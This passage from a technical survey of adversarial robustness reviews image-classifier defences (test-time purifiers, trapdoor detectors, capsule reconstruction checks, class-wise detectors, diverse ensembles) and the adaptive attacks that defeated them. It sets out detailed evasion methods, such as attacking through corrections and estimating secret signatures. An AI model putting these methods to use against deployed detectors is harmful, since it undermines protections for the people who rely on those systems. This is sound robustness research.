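AutoAttack is also not designed to push an image further once the label is wrong. Its successful images may therefore lie close to the decision boundary, where a small correction can restore the right label.

### Two related purifiers

Croce and colleagues found similar problems in two other defences that correct the input. Shi and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier together with a self-supervised task. In the version Croce and colleagues tested, the task measures the difference between the classifier's outputs for two altered copies of an image. The defence adjusts the image in five gradient steps to reduce this difference, repeats the process with eleven budgets and keeps the best result.

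The defence's reported accuracy of 51.02% came from transferring a one-step attack. One-step attacks often did better than PGD in the original tests, which is a warning sign because an attack with many steps should be at least as strong. Croce and colleagues attacked the whole procedure, averaging the gradients at the intermediate images and the final corrected image so that the attack pushed the entire path of the correction towards a wrong label. After 1,000 steps, accuracy was 3.7%.

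AID-purifier (Hwang and colleagues, 2021) learns what counts as natural by training a second network to distinguish clean images from adversarial ones. It then changes each input so that this network scores it as cleaner. Hwang and colleagues also tried attacking a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the second network's output, but this worked no better than an attack that ignored the defence. When Croce and colleagues optimised an attack through the correction step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below that of the classifier without the defence.

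| Defence | Static model | Reported with defence | Direct attack on defence | Time per image, relative to static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 59.4% | 63.83% | 58.4% | 407× |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.0% | 51.02% | 3.7% | 518× |
| Hwang and colleagues | 49.3% | 52.65% | 43.8% | 40× |

AID-purifier helped on photographs of house numbers, where the static model had only 10.5% robust accuracy. With the defence, accuracy was 62.0% under a transfer attack, 29.1% under a direct attack and 25.0% under a longer one. But Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training achieves more than 40% robust accuracy on this dataset.

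None of the nine defences improved on a static model that was already robust. The largest real gain came from a defence by Yoon and colleagues, which adds noise to the image and removes it with a generative model. It raised an unprotected classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.7%, about half of the 69.71% its designers had reported. Croce and colleagues still consider test-time defences promising, especially if they require more extra computation from the attacker than from the defender.

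### Adding more tasks and constraints

One response to these problems is to give the attacker more structure to preserve. Lawhon and colleagues correct the image using the contrastive task and two others. One network predicts how far the image has been rotated, and another fills in its missing centre. Each correction step follows the gradient of the contrastive loss and then that of one of the two added tasks, which alternate from step to step.

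| Correction | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 89.7% |
| Contrastive task only | 65.3% | 86.6% |
| Three tasks | 65.6% | 87.7% |

The two additional tasks raised accuracy under attack by 0.3 points, which could be chance, since Lawhon and colleagues put the standard error of their accuracy figures at up to 0.4 points. The benefit was clearer on clean images, where the three-task correction did 1.1 points better than the contrastive one, though still two points worse than no correction. Lawhon and colleagues reused the earlier defence-aware attack, which again did no better than standard PGD. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy would remain after an attack through the correction, the kind of attack that had removed the whole gain from the single-task version.

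Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Perception through Equivariance*, go much further in the number of constraints. A network is equivariant if moving the picture moves its features in the same way. If $g$ flips an image, for example, then flipping the image, computing the features $F$ and flipping the features back should give the same result as computing them directly:

$$F(x) = g^{-1}\big(F(g(x))\big)$$

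The defence looks for a small correction that restores this agreement for several flips, rotations and changes of size. Each position in a feature map provides its own comparison, so a map of 100 by 100 positions provides 10,000. The method can also protect networks that label each pixel or outline each object. In the equivariance paper, Mao and colleagues report gains of up to 15 percentage points, and robustness rose as they used more of the comparisons.

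They extend the earlier theorem to many tasks and prove that the upper bound on accuracy, though not necessarily accuracy itself, rises with each right answer that adds information about the class. The number of constraints is also a poor measure of their effect. By the linear formula for random constraints, 10,000 of them on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, would leave the attacker with 97% of the original strength. Equivariance constraints are not random, so they may restrict an attack much more, depending on how closely they align with the classifier's weak directions.

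The evaluation of the equivariance defence fills the main gap in the 2021 paper. In addition to a weighted sum, the designers used BPDA to attack through the correction, and they report that the defence still improved robustness. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the BPDA approximation was. The designers treated the correction as the identity when computing gradients, which Croce and colleagues warn can be weak for procedures with many steps. Croce and colleagues had used the intermediate images to strengthen their own attack on the purifier by Shi and colleagues. The equivariance defence also adds random noise to its own gradients, so a strong attack would have to average over that noise.

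### Rejecting images that disagree with their copies

BEYOND, the detector by He and colleagues, requires an attacker to preserve an image's natural structure as well as fool the classifier, because it rejects images whose altered copies differ too much from them in label or features. A separate self-supervised network provides the features and the copies' labels.

He and colleagues argue that these checks require perturbations of different sizes. Cropping or recolouring an image weakens a perturbation, so the attacker needs a large one to change the labels of the copies. A large perturbation also changes the features, which should make the similarity check harder to pass. But that check compares the attacked image with its own copies, so a perturbation that moves them all to the same new point in feature space would satisfy both checks. This fits their results at large budgets, where the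 attacker could pursue both aims together. Above 16/255, their attack broke the detector completely.

At 8/255, BEYOND was already weak when it protected an ordinary classifier. Robust accuracy was 13.8% under Orthogonal PGD, as reported earlier, and 8.0% under selective PGD, counted in the same way. An attacker can try both methods on each image, so the true figure is at most 8.0%.

With an adversarially trained classifier, the corresponding results were 94.5% and 91.5%. Other results in the same paper show that these high figures are not worst cases. He and colleagues also combined BEYOND with four adversarially trained classifiers and ran AutoAttack, which ignores the detector. Robust accuracy was between 81.3% and 84.4%. An attack designed to evade the detector should do at least as well as one that ignores it. The first figures may be higher partly because orthogonal PGD, as Bryniarski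 and colleagues ran it, targets one randomly chosen wrong label, while AutoAttack succeeds with any wrong label.

He and colleagues also compared BEYOND with the contrastive correction under a more general adaptive attack. With an ordinary classifier, BEYOND had 19.5% robust accuracy and the correction had 19.0%. With an adversarially trained classifier, BEYOND had 93.2% and the correction had 75.1%. That 75.1% is far above the 58.4% that Croce and colleagues measured for the correction, and above the static robust accuracy of all four adversarially trained classifiers in the AutoAttack test, which ranged from 62.2% to 66.2%. Since Croce and colleagues found no benefit from the correction when they attacked it directly, the attack in this comparison was probably too weak to establish how robust either defence is.

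### Corrections for vision-language classifiers

Recent work applies test-time correction to CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. CLIP classifies an image by choosing the class description whose position in that space, or embedding, is closest to the image's. It can therefore handle classes without a separate classifier trained for them. But it is very easy to attack, and adversarial training takes a lot of computation for a model of this size.

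*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes a counterattack that needs no training and no second network. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of the incoming image, the defence looks for the small change that moves the embedding furthest away:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le 4/255}\; \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2$$

The idea is that an attacked image has a corrupted embedding, so moving away from that embedding should help. As with the earlier corrections, the attacker only needs the final label to be wrong. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) uses several altered views of the image to guide the counterattack, and reports consistent gains on 20 datasets. According to its supplement, the choice of views can limit robustness, particularly for medical and satellite images, where it is harder to know which alterations preserve the meaning.

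Tests of a similar defence give reason for caution about this approach. The 2025 paper identifies hedge defence (Wu and colleagues, 2021) as the most similar method for other models. Hedge defence changes an image to raise the classifier's loss for all classes at once, in the hope that wrong labels are less stable than right ones. When Croce and colleagues tested it on three adversarially trained models, robust accuracy fell from 63.0% to 61.0% on one, stayed at 59.2% on another and rose from 45.0% to 45.2% on the third.

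*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares eight test-time defences for CLIP, including the counterattack and hedge defence. It also includes anti-adversary, a 2022 method by Alfarra and colleagues that changes an image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already gives.

| Defence | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 68.1% | 0.6% | 93.4% | 1.1% |
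| Counterattack | 54.7% | 35.8% | 94.1% | 18.4% |
| Hedge defence | 66.4% | 10.1% | 92.1% | 40.5% |
| Anti-adversary | 68.0% | 37.1% | 89.3% | 78.5% |

The counterattack improves accuracy under attack on both datasets, but on ImageNet it lowers accuracy on clean images by 13 points. CLIP alone has almost no robustness, so nearly all of the accuracy under attack depends on the correction. The same was true of the purifier by Shi and colleagues, and a direct attack reduced its accuracy from 51.02% to 3.7%.

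The anti-adversary results are the hardest to believe. Croce and colleagues point out that making a classifier more confident in its own label leaves the label unchanged, apart from rare numerical errors. In their tests on an adversarially trained model, accuracy under an attack that used only predicted labels was 66.6% both with and without the defence. If the version for CLIP works the same way, an image that fools CLIP alone should also fool the defended model, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 should be close to 1.1%, not 78.5%.

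## Can a defence make attacks recognisable, or force them to change what the image shows?

The defences covered so far look for signs that an attack has disturbed an image. A defender can also try to decide in advance what a successful attack will look like. One way is to plant a weakness that leaves a known mark on any attack that uses it. Another is to accept a label only if the image contains evidence for it, so that an attacker who wants a cat labelled "dog" has to add dog-like features to the image.

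### Planting a weakness

Shan and colleagues adapt a technique from backdoor attacks, in which someone corrupts a model's training data so that a certain pattern always produces a certain label. In their defence, the model's owner does this deliberately. For each label $t$, the owner creates a trapdoor $\Delta_t$, a pattern of five small squares of random noise scattered across the image. The owner blends the pattern into training images of other classes at 10% strength, so a pixel value of 100 under a pattern value of 200 becomes 110. The training then minimises

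$$L(x, y) + \lambda \sum_{t \neq y} L(x + \Delta_t,\, t)$$

The first term trains the model to classify clean images correctly. The second trains it to output "dog" whenever an image contains the pattern for "dog", whatever else the image shows. This gives a gradient attack towards "dog" an easy direction to follow, because a small change towards the pattern sharply lowers the loss.

Images that contain the same trapdoor produce similar activity inside the network. The owner records the average as the trapdoor's signature:

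$$S_t = \mathbb{E}_x\big[g(x + \Delta_t)\big]$$

Here $g$ gives the activations just before the network's output layer. When the classifier assigns label $t$ to a new image, the detector computes the cosine similarity between that image's activations and $S_t$. It rejects the image if the similarity is above a threshold set using clean images.

Shan and colleagues tested the defence on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and faces. With a trapdoor for every label and a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught at least 94% of the images from each of six standard attacks. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one percentage point at most, even though the face model contained 1,283 trapdoors. None of the six attacks was designed to avoid the signature.

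The accompanying theorem shows that an attack will probably succeed if its adversarial image has nearly the same features as an image with the trapdoor. The defence depends on the converse, that every successful adversarial image has such features. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved this.

The training objective also does not remove the model's other weaknesses. Shan and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on the original model, which had no trapdoors, fooled the retrained model at most 3% of the time. This result covers only the old perturbations, and the retrained model could have new weaknesses unrelated to the trapdoors.

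### How attackers avoided the trapdoors

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, found such weaknesses in two and a half hours, and recorded every keystroke. He first used the usual weighted sum, with the cosine as the detector's score. He measured the result by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Shan and colleagues had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks, and Carlini's attack reduced it to 0.46 at a budget of 8/255.

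The designers had tried an attack of the same form without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference. The weight may partly explain it, since he found that 5 was too small, 10 was too large and 8 worked.

His second attack, an early version of orthogonal PGD, lowered the AUC to 0.02, meaning that clean images nearly always resembled the trapdoor more than attacked ones did. At a false positive rate of 10%, the detector caught no attacks.

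Keeping the signature secret did not help either. An attacker can estimate it by running an ordinary attack on many images and averaging the resulting activations, then use the estimate in its place. The more reliably a trapdoor draws ordinary attacks, the more accurate this estimate becomes.

Carlini also argues that a detector can catch at most half of all attacks if the attacker has two adversarial versions of an image with perpendicular activations and picks one at random. This is true only if the detector has a single signature and a cosine similarity threshold above about 0.71. A signature halfway between the two activations has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each, so a detector with a lower threshold could catch both versions.

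Shan and colleagues included Carlini's attacks in the final version of their paper and agreed that the attacks broke the basic defence. They then tried two countermeasures on handwritten digits. One compares only a random 5% of the neurons with the signature, and the other plants several trapdoors for each label. Random sampling reduced the success rate from nearly 90% to about 40% for an attacker who knew the signature. The two countermeasures together brought it below 40% for an attacker who had to estimate the signature. Shan and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they do not report an attack that averages over the random choice of neurons, which would be the natural next step for an attacker.

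In 2021 Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a version that ignores a random sample of neurons. On CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 5%, orthogonal PGD succeeded in every targeted attack at a budget of 0.01. The designers had measured a success rate of 2% in their own tests. The attack still usually succeeded when Bryniarski and colleagues set the detector to reject half of all clean images. Their table gives a success rate of at least 92% for this setting, while their text gives more than 99.9%. The designers confirmed that the images evaded their detector.

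Shan and colleagues also suggested drawing a new sample of neurons for each image. Bryniarski and colleagues do not mention doing this, so their result is weaker evidence against that variant. In the version they attacked, the trapdoors made some adversarial examples easy to find but did not stop attackers from finding others.

### Redrawing the image from its label

In *DARCCC*, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) proposed a test that, unlike a planted pattern, depends on what the image shows. It uses a capsule network, whose neurons work in groups called capsules. The final layer has one capsule for each class. The length of the capsule's output vector represents how strongly the network detects the class, and the vector's direction describes how the object appears, such as its pose.

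The network picks the class with the longest vector. It passes this vector, $v_{f(x)}$, to a second network $r$, which tries to redraw the image, and it sets the vectors of all the other classes to zero. The detector rejects the image if the drawing is too far from the original:

$$\big\|r(v_{f(x)}) - x\big\|_2 > \theta$$

If an attack gets an 8 labelled "3", the second network has to redraw the picture as a 3, which should not match the 8 in the input. The attacker can avoid this mismatch by making the input look like a 3. But the second network is also a neural network, so the attacker might instead find an unusual vector for "3" that makes it draw an 8.

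*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* tested the idea with a false positive rate of about 5%. On handwritten digits, ordinary targeted PGD produced the chosen label in 86% of cases, and the detector caught all of them. The designers then built a "reconstructive attack", which takes two steps in each round:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta + c\,\beta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta, y)\big)$$

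$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta - c\,(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta \|r(v_{f(x+\delta)}) - (x+\delta)\|_2\big)$$

The first step pushes the image towards a wrong label, and the second makes the image easier to redraw. The number $\beta$ divides the step size $c$ between them.

When attackers could aim for any wrong label, 37.9% of the attacked digits received a wrong label and passed the detector. The figure was 75.5% for small pictures of clothing and 97.5% for photographs of house numbers. The designers warn that pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity for colour images. They also doubt that the method suits ImageNet, where a network would have to redraw a whole background from information about a single object.

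A comparison with ordinary networks makes it less clear why the method worked on digits. An ordinary network that redrew the image from class-specific features let 87.7% of attacks through, while one that used all its features let through 70.5%. Tying the redrawn image to the predicted class therefore made detection worse on digits, though it helped slightly on the other two datasets. Another part of the capsule network's design must have contributed to its much better result.

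In a capsule network, many small capsules vote on each class, and repeated rounds of "routing" give more weight to votes that agree. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) suspected that routing was spoiling the attacker's gradients, so their attack skips it and uses the plain average of the votes. Against a CIFAR-10 capsule network with no detector, this lowered accuracy under PGD from 17.3% to 4.8%.

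They then added the same shortcut to the reconstructive attack. The table shows the share of attacked images that received a wrong label and escaped detection.

| Images | Designers' attack | Same type of attack, run by Gu and colleagues | Attack on the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 37.9% | 57.8% | 67.1% |
| Clothing | 75.5% | 78.2% | 86.1% |
| House numbers | 97.5% | 94.7% | 96.8% |

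The first column may not be strictly comparable with the others, because the two groups trained their own networks and may have used different attack settings. The last two columns are comparable, and attacking the votes helped the attacker on all three datasets. The detector still stopped a fair number of attacks on digits, where 93.4% changed the label but only 67.1% also got past the detector.

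### Adding two more reconstruction tests

Qin and colleagues strengthened the detector with two further tests. An image now passes only if:

1. The drawing made from the predicted class is close to the image.
2. It is closer than the drawing made from any other class.
3. The classifier gives the drawing the same label as the image.

They also trained the network to meet the third condition on clean images. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, their strongest attack produced the target label and passed all three tests in 28.9% of cases. By comparison, attacks designed against the earlier detectors by Roth and colleagues and by Hosseini and colleagues had almost always evaded them.

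Much of this advantage comes from the classifier, before any of the tests apply. Ordinary targeted PGD, which ignores the detector, produced the target label only 49.3% of the time. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, at almost the same budget, it succeeded 99.97% of the time against an ordinary network and 65.9% against a capsule network, both without adversarial training. Attacking the capsule network's votes raised its figure to 75.4%, so at least some of its resistance came from poor gradients. Attacking the votes may not help against the newer model, since its version for house numbers has only one round of routing.

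The attack by Qin and colleagues also has a flaw in its formula. Like the earlier reconstructive attack, it alternates between changing the label and passing the tests. The second part uses the label that the classifier currently gives the image, $f(x')$, instead of the target label $t$. Until the label of an attacked 8 changes, this part therefore works against the first, making the image easier to redraw as an 8 and the classifier more likely to call the drawing an 8. On house numbers, adding the second part lowered the rate at which the attack produced the target label from 96.0% to 69.0%. Qin and colleagues treat this drop as a consequence of avoiding detection, but the flaw in the formula may explain some of it.

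The attack was not directly designed to pass the second test. Qin and colleagues had included a term for it, which raised the average distance between the image and the drawings from all other classes, but they set its weight to zero because it made the attack less successful. They suspected that the two aims conflict, since all the drawings share information about the background. The average is also the wrong quantity to raise. Suppose the drawing from the predicted class is at distance 5 and the other two are at 4 and 20. Raising the 20 to 30 increases the average, but the image still fails because the drawing at distance 4 is closer than the one from the predicted class.

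The 28.9% is therefore best read as a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. A better test would target $t$ throughout and use the closest competing drawing instead of the average.

### Training one robust detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, look for evidence of a class without redrawing anything. They train a separate detector $h_k$ for each class $k$, which should output 1 for clean images of that class and 0 for anything else, including images that an attacker has altered to look like members of the class:

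$$\min_{\theta_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(h_k(x+\delta), 0\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\Big[L\big(h_k(x), 1\big)\Big]$$

The training is asymmetrical because it perturbs only images from other classes. To train the "dog" detector, PGD perturbs images of cats, trucks and other non-dogs to maximise the detector's confidence that they show dogs, and the detector learns to reject them. The detector has to resist every perturbation within the budget, including those that would never make the classifier label the image "dog".

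The two versions of this defence described earlier use the same detectors. The integrated mode applies the detector for the class that an ordinary classifier predicts. The generative mode outputs the class whose detector scores highest, and can reject the image if that score is low.

The multi-targeted attack by Tramèr and colleagues still left the integrated mode with 11% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the generative mode with 37%. Most of the other detectors described so far had no robust accuracy under a strong attack at this budget. Adversarial training probably explains the difference. The detectors used in both modes were trained on PGD attacks against them, whereas the trapdoor detector, for example, was never trained on attacks against itself.

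Such training does not always work. Hosseini and colleagues repeatedly retrained their detector on new attacks with almost no improvement, but that detector received only the classifier's logits, which an attacker could manipulate easily. The detectors by Yin and colleagues take the whole image as input, but their robustness still depended on the training step size. CIFAR-10 detectors trained with the step size that Mądry and colleagues had used for a classifier did not become robust. The evidence for the method is experimental because PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, although Yin and colleagues describe the method as giving a performance guarantee.

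The single detectors did much better in tests than the whole system. Two of the CIFAR-10 detectors had AUCs of 0.92 and 0.95 even after 500 attack steps. But an attacker who will accept any wrong label can try nine detectors and needs to fool only one. If each detector wrongly accepted 20% of attacked images, and these errors were independent, the attack would fail against all nine for only $0.8^9$, or 13%, of images. Real errors are not independent, but the example shows how a system can be much weaker than its individual detectors.

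The integrated mode is especially vulnerable because an attacker can make its ordinary classifier output almost any label, and then only has to fool the detector for that label. In the generative mode, the wrong class's detector must also score higher than the true class's detector. This extra requirement may explain why the generative mode kept more of its robustness.

Even so, both modes performed worse than plain adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues list this defence among those trained against attacks that were too weak, which leaves a model open to stronger ones.

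Generative classifiers apply the same idea using probabilities. They estimate how likely an image is for each class, $p(x \mid y)$, and choose the class with the highest $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. If the image is improbable under the chosen class, a detector can reject it. The complicated defence that Tramèr and colleagues evaded by copying features was a generative classifier by Yingzhen Li and colleagues. Its CIFAR-10 version modelled another network's features instead of pixels, so an image of a cat altered to produce a truck's features in that network was probable under the truck class, even though it still showed a cat.

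### When does an altered image stop being adversarial?

Several of these designers argue that some successful attacks should not count against their defences. If a person also sees a 3 in the altered picture of an 8, the classifier's label "3" is correct. Qin and colleagues call such an attack "deflected".

A small budget can change the true class of a faint image, but standard tests ignore this possibility because they assume it cannot happen. With a budget of 16/255, an attacker can darken a bright digit by 16 levels and brighten its background by 16. This erases any digit that differs from its background by up to 32 levels, and the attacker can draw parts of another digit just as faintly.

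Frosst and colleagues had reported that images which fooled their capsule network and passed its detector typically resembled the class it assigned them. The later capsule paper supported this with a random sample of house numbers attacked at a budget of 25/255, many of which looked like the target digit. It also found that attacks on clothing pictures succeeded much more often between similar classes, a pattern that was much weaker for ordinary networks. These comparisons were informal, and nobody had asked independent observers what they saw.

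Qin and colleagues tested whether attacks on images of house numbers changed what people saw. They collected labels for 1,500 images, each from five people who did not know the purpose of the study. The attacks had a budget of 16/255, twice the common one. Some were black-box attacks, in which the attacker builds the images on a substitute model. Counting only unanimous answers, people gave the target label to 69.7% of the black-box attacks that had fooled the defended network and escaped detection. The corresponding figure for an ordinary network was 14.3%.

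This is good evidence that many of the undetected attacks had changed the digit, but weaker evidence that an attacker has to change it. White-box attacks, which matter more for judging a defence, produced fewer deflected images. The attacker also had no reason to keep the original digit recognisable, so other undetected images might still look like the original.

The effect was also less reliable on more varied pictures. Qin and colleagues chose one deflected CIFAR-10 example for each class, at a budget of 25/255, but they acknowledge that attacked CIFAR-10 images do not reliably resemble the target class. Many just become harder to identify. A network that confidently labels an unclear picture "truck" has still made a mistake, even if the picture no longer clearly shows a cat.

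Yin and colleagues make a similar claim for their generative mode. Attacks on it gave CIFAR-10 images more visible features of the target class than attacks on an adversarially trained classifier did, but the two systems made about as many errors as each other at the same budget. Some of the generative system's errors may have been correct labels for the altered images, but Yin and colleagues showed example images and did not ask people to label them.

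A convincing test would give the attacker a third objective, to keep the original class recognisable. The attacker could, for example, generate many undetected images from each original and select those that look most like it. People who have not seen the originals could then label the selected images, with the option to answer "unclear". Suppose 289 of 1,000 attacks escape detection, as in the CIFAR-10 result, and people still see the original class in 100 of them. The defence then has at least 100 clear failures, and reporting either 289 failures or none would be misleading.

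Running the attack at smaller budgets would be a simpler check. At a budget where people still label almost every altered image correctly, an image that the model mislabels and the detector misses is a genuine adversarial example. The adversarially trained baseline should go through the same human test, because some of its errors may also come from images whose content has changed.

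## Is it harder to fool several models, tasks or resolutions at once?

In the last of the four designs, several networks, or several parts of one network, make predictions from the same image, so an attacker has to fool them all with one perturbation within a fixed size limit.

### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They built white-box attacks on three combinations:

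- Feature Squeezing compares the classifier's predictions for the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. Its designers expected colour reduction to erase small changes to many pixels, and smoothing to erase large changes to a few.
- An ensemble for handwritten digits has one general classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on some of the ten classes. Ten specialists cover any given class, so an attacker who wants a unanimous wrong answer must fool eleven networks.
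- The third combination joins three detectors that other groups had designed separately, and rejects an image if any one of them objects.

The attacks broke all three. The table gives the average L2 length of the perturbations.

| Defence | Images | No defence | Colour reduction alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature Squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
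| General classifier and specialists | Digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The CIFAR-10 perturbations are tiny. For comparison, changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. On digits, however, the length of 4.76 is enough to turn about 23 pixels from black to white, so Feature Squeezing did make the attack harder.

One result in the table looks wrong. On CIFAR-10, evading the full Feature Squeezing detector took less distortion than evading colour reduction alone. An image that passes the full detector will normally keep its wrong label after colour reduction, so evading the full detector should take at least as much distortion. The attack on colour reduction had no gradient through the rounding step, so it probably used more distortion than it needed.

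He and colleagues also tested whether images made to evade one of the three detectors evaded the others. Images made to evade the detector by Metzen and colleagues also evaded the other two 51% and 92% of the time. For images made to evade the detector by Feinman and colleagues, the rates were only 21% and 18%. So for some pairs of detectors, an attacker who evaded one usually evaded the other without trying to.

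### How far one perturbation stretches

Later designers tried to make the networks disagree on purpose. The linear example from earlier shows what they could hope to gain. Take $M$ networks and let each have a direction of length one in which its margin falls fastest. Suppose every pair of these directions has cosine $c$. An attacker who wants equal progress against all the networks moves along the sum of the directions. Compared with an attack on a single network, the progress against each is

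$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\,c}{M}}$$

| Number of networks | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

An attacker needs 2.24 times the usual L2 budget to fool five networks whose gradients are perpendicular. But if each pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of 0.5, an attack on 100 networks at once still has 71% of the effect on each that the same budget would have on one network alone, so the correlation between gradients soon matters more than the number of networks.

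Negative cosines would help the defender more, but many directions cannot all point away from one another. With five networks, the lowest cosine that all pairs can share is −0.25. At that value the formula gives zero, and no small step lowers all five margins at once.

This calculation assumes, often wrongly, that the attacker has to fool every network and that the gradients at the clean image still describe how the networks behave further from it.

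### Networks that give different answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained networks to disagree about the wrong classes. For an image of a cat, all of them should favour "cat", but one might put "dog" second and another "truck". The training loss is

$$\sum_m L(f_m(x), y) \;-\; \alpha\, H(f(x)) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{Vol}^2$$

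The first term trains each network $f_m$ to be accurate. $H$ is the entropy of the networks' combined prediction $f(x)$, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. In the last term, each network's probabilities for the wrong classes are scaled to form a vector of length one, and $\mathrm{Vol}$ is the volume these vectors span. This volume is zero if two networks divide probability among the wrong classes in the same proportions.

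Networks can give different outputs without their gradients disagreeing, a distinction that *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also draws. Suppose one network gives "cat", "dog" and "truck" the logits $4-a$, 2 and 0, and another gives them $4-a$, 0 and 2, where $a$ is a number that the attacker controls. The networks disagree about "dog" and "truck", but raising $a$ above 2 fools both. Averaging their logits gives $4-a$, 1 and 1, so the attacker must raise $a$ above 3 to fool the pair together. The disagreement widens the margin without giving the attacker conflicting objectives. Conversely, two networks with logits $4-a$, 2, 0 and $4-b$, 2, 0, where $b$ is a separate number that the attacker controls, give identical logits when $a$ and $b$ are both zero, yet their gradients are perpendicular.

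Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one. At a budget of 0.02, their ensemble even beat an adversarially trained network, by 30.4% to 27.8%. Tramèr and colleagues thought this unlikely and found that the original attacks had used only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Such an attack can get from the clean image to the edge of the budget only if every step goes the same way. They strengthened the attack in stages:

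| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Adding an attack that starts from a badly distorted image | 5% |
| Repeating that attack | 0% |

The added attack starts from an image that the ensemble already mislabels, far outside the perturbation budget, and follows the decision boundary back towards the original image. An adversarial perturbation within the budget existed for every image tested, and the ensemble had only made it slower to find.

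Error-correcting output codes give each network a different task. Verma and Swami (2019) assigned each class a string of zeros and ones and trained each network to predict one digit of it. The system outputs the class whose string is closest to the predictions. If the strings for "cat" and "dog" differ in six places, an attacker needs to fool only four of those six networks to bring the predictions closer to "dog" than to "cat".

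The designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure cannot be right, because a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn the whole image mid-grey, and then a classifier with ten classes can only guess. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to several functions that the code used to combine the predictions, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing those functions and using a margin loss brought accuracy at 0.031 below 20%. Targeting each wrong class five times brought it below 5%.

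*Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Philippon and Gagné, 2023) revisits error-correcting output codes with a different architecture and more diverse networks. It reports that this version resists adaptive attacks better than an ordinary ensemble, and that adversarial training improves it further. This is a weaker claim than the original one, because ordinary ensembles resist such attacks poorly.

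A third ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among one normal network and two that store their numbers with very low precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities. Fooling two networks would have been enough, but this attack on all three still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031.

### Penalising gradients that point the same way

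Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, worked on the gradients directly. They added a penalty to the training loss that grows when the gradients of any two networks align:

$$\log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x L_a,\, \nabla_x L_b)\big)$$

The sum runs over all pairs, and the exponential gives most weight to the most closely aligned pair. With five networks on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 0.03, the penalty raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 8.6% to 50.0%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%.

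However, these were transfer attacks, which the attacker built on separate networks without seeing the defended ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi claim robustness only to attacks of this kind. A perturbation designed for one network may well fail against another whose gradient is perpendicular, but a white-box attacker can choose a direction between the two gradients. In the linear example, such a perturbation still makes 71% of the usual progress against each network.

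DVERGE, a 2020 method by Yang and colleagues, also tries to stop attacks from transferring. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) describes how DVERGE builds images whose features in one network match those of a different picture, much like the feature adversaries described earlier. It then trains the other networks to label these images correctly.

*TRS* (2021) proves that perpendicular gradients do not by themselves keep attacks from transferring. The networks must also be smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly as the image changes. A small example shows why. Let two networks have the margins

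$$1 - a + 0.01\sin(100b) \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - a - 0.01\sin(100b)$$

At the clean image, where $a$ and $b$ are zero, the gradients are $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, which are perpendicular. Based on those gradients, fooling both networks should take 41% more budget than fooling one. But the ripples are only 0.01 high, so the two margins are almost identical everywhere, and fooling both takes only about 1% more. Training with a gradient penalty could produce ripples like these instead of a real difference between the networks.

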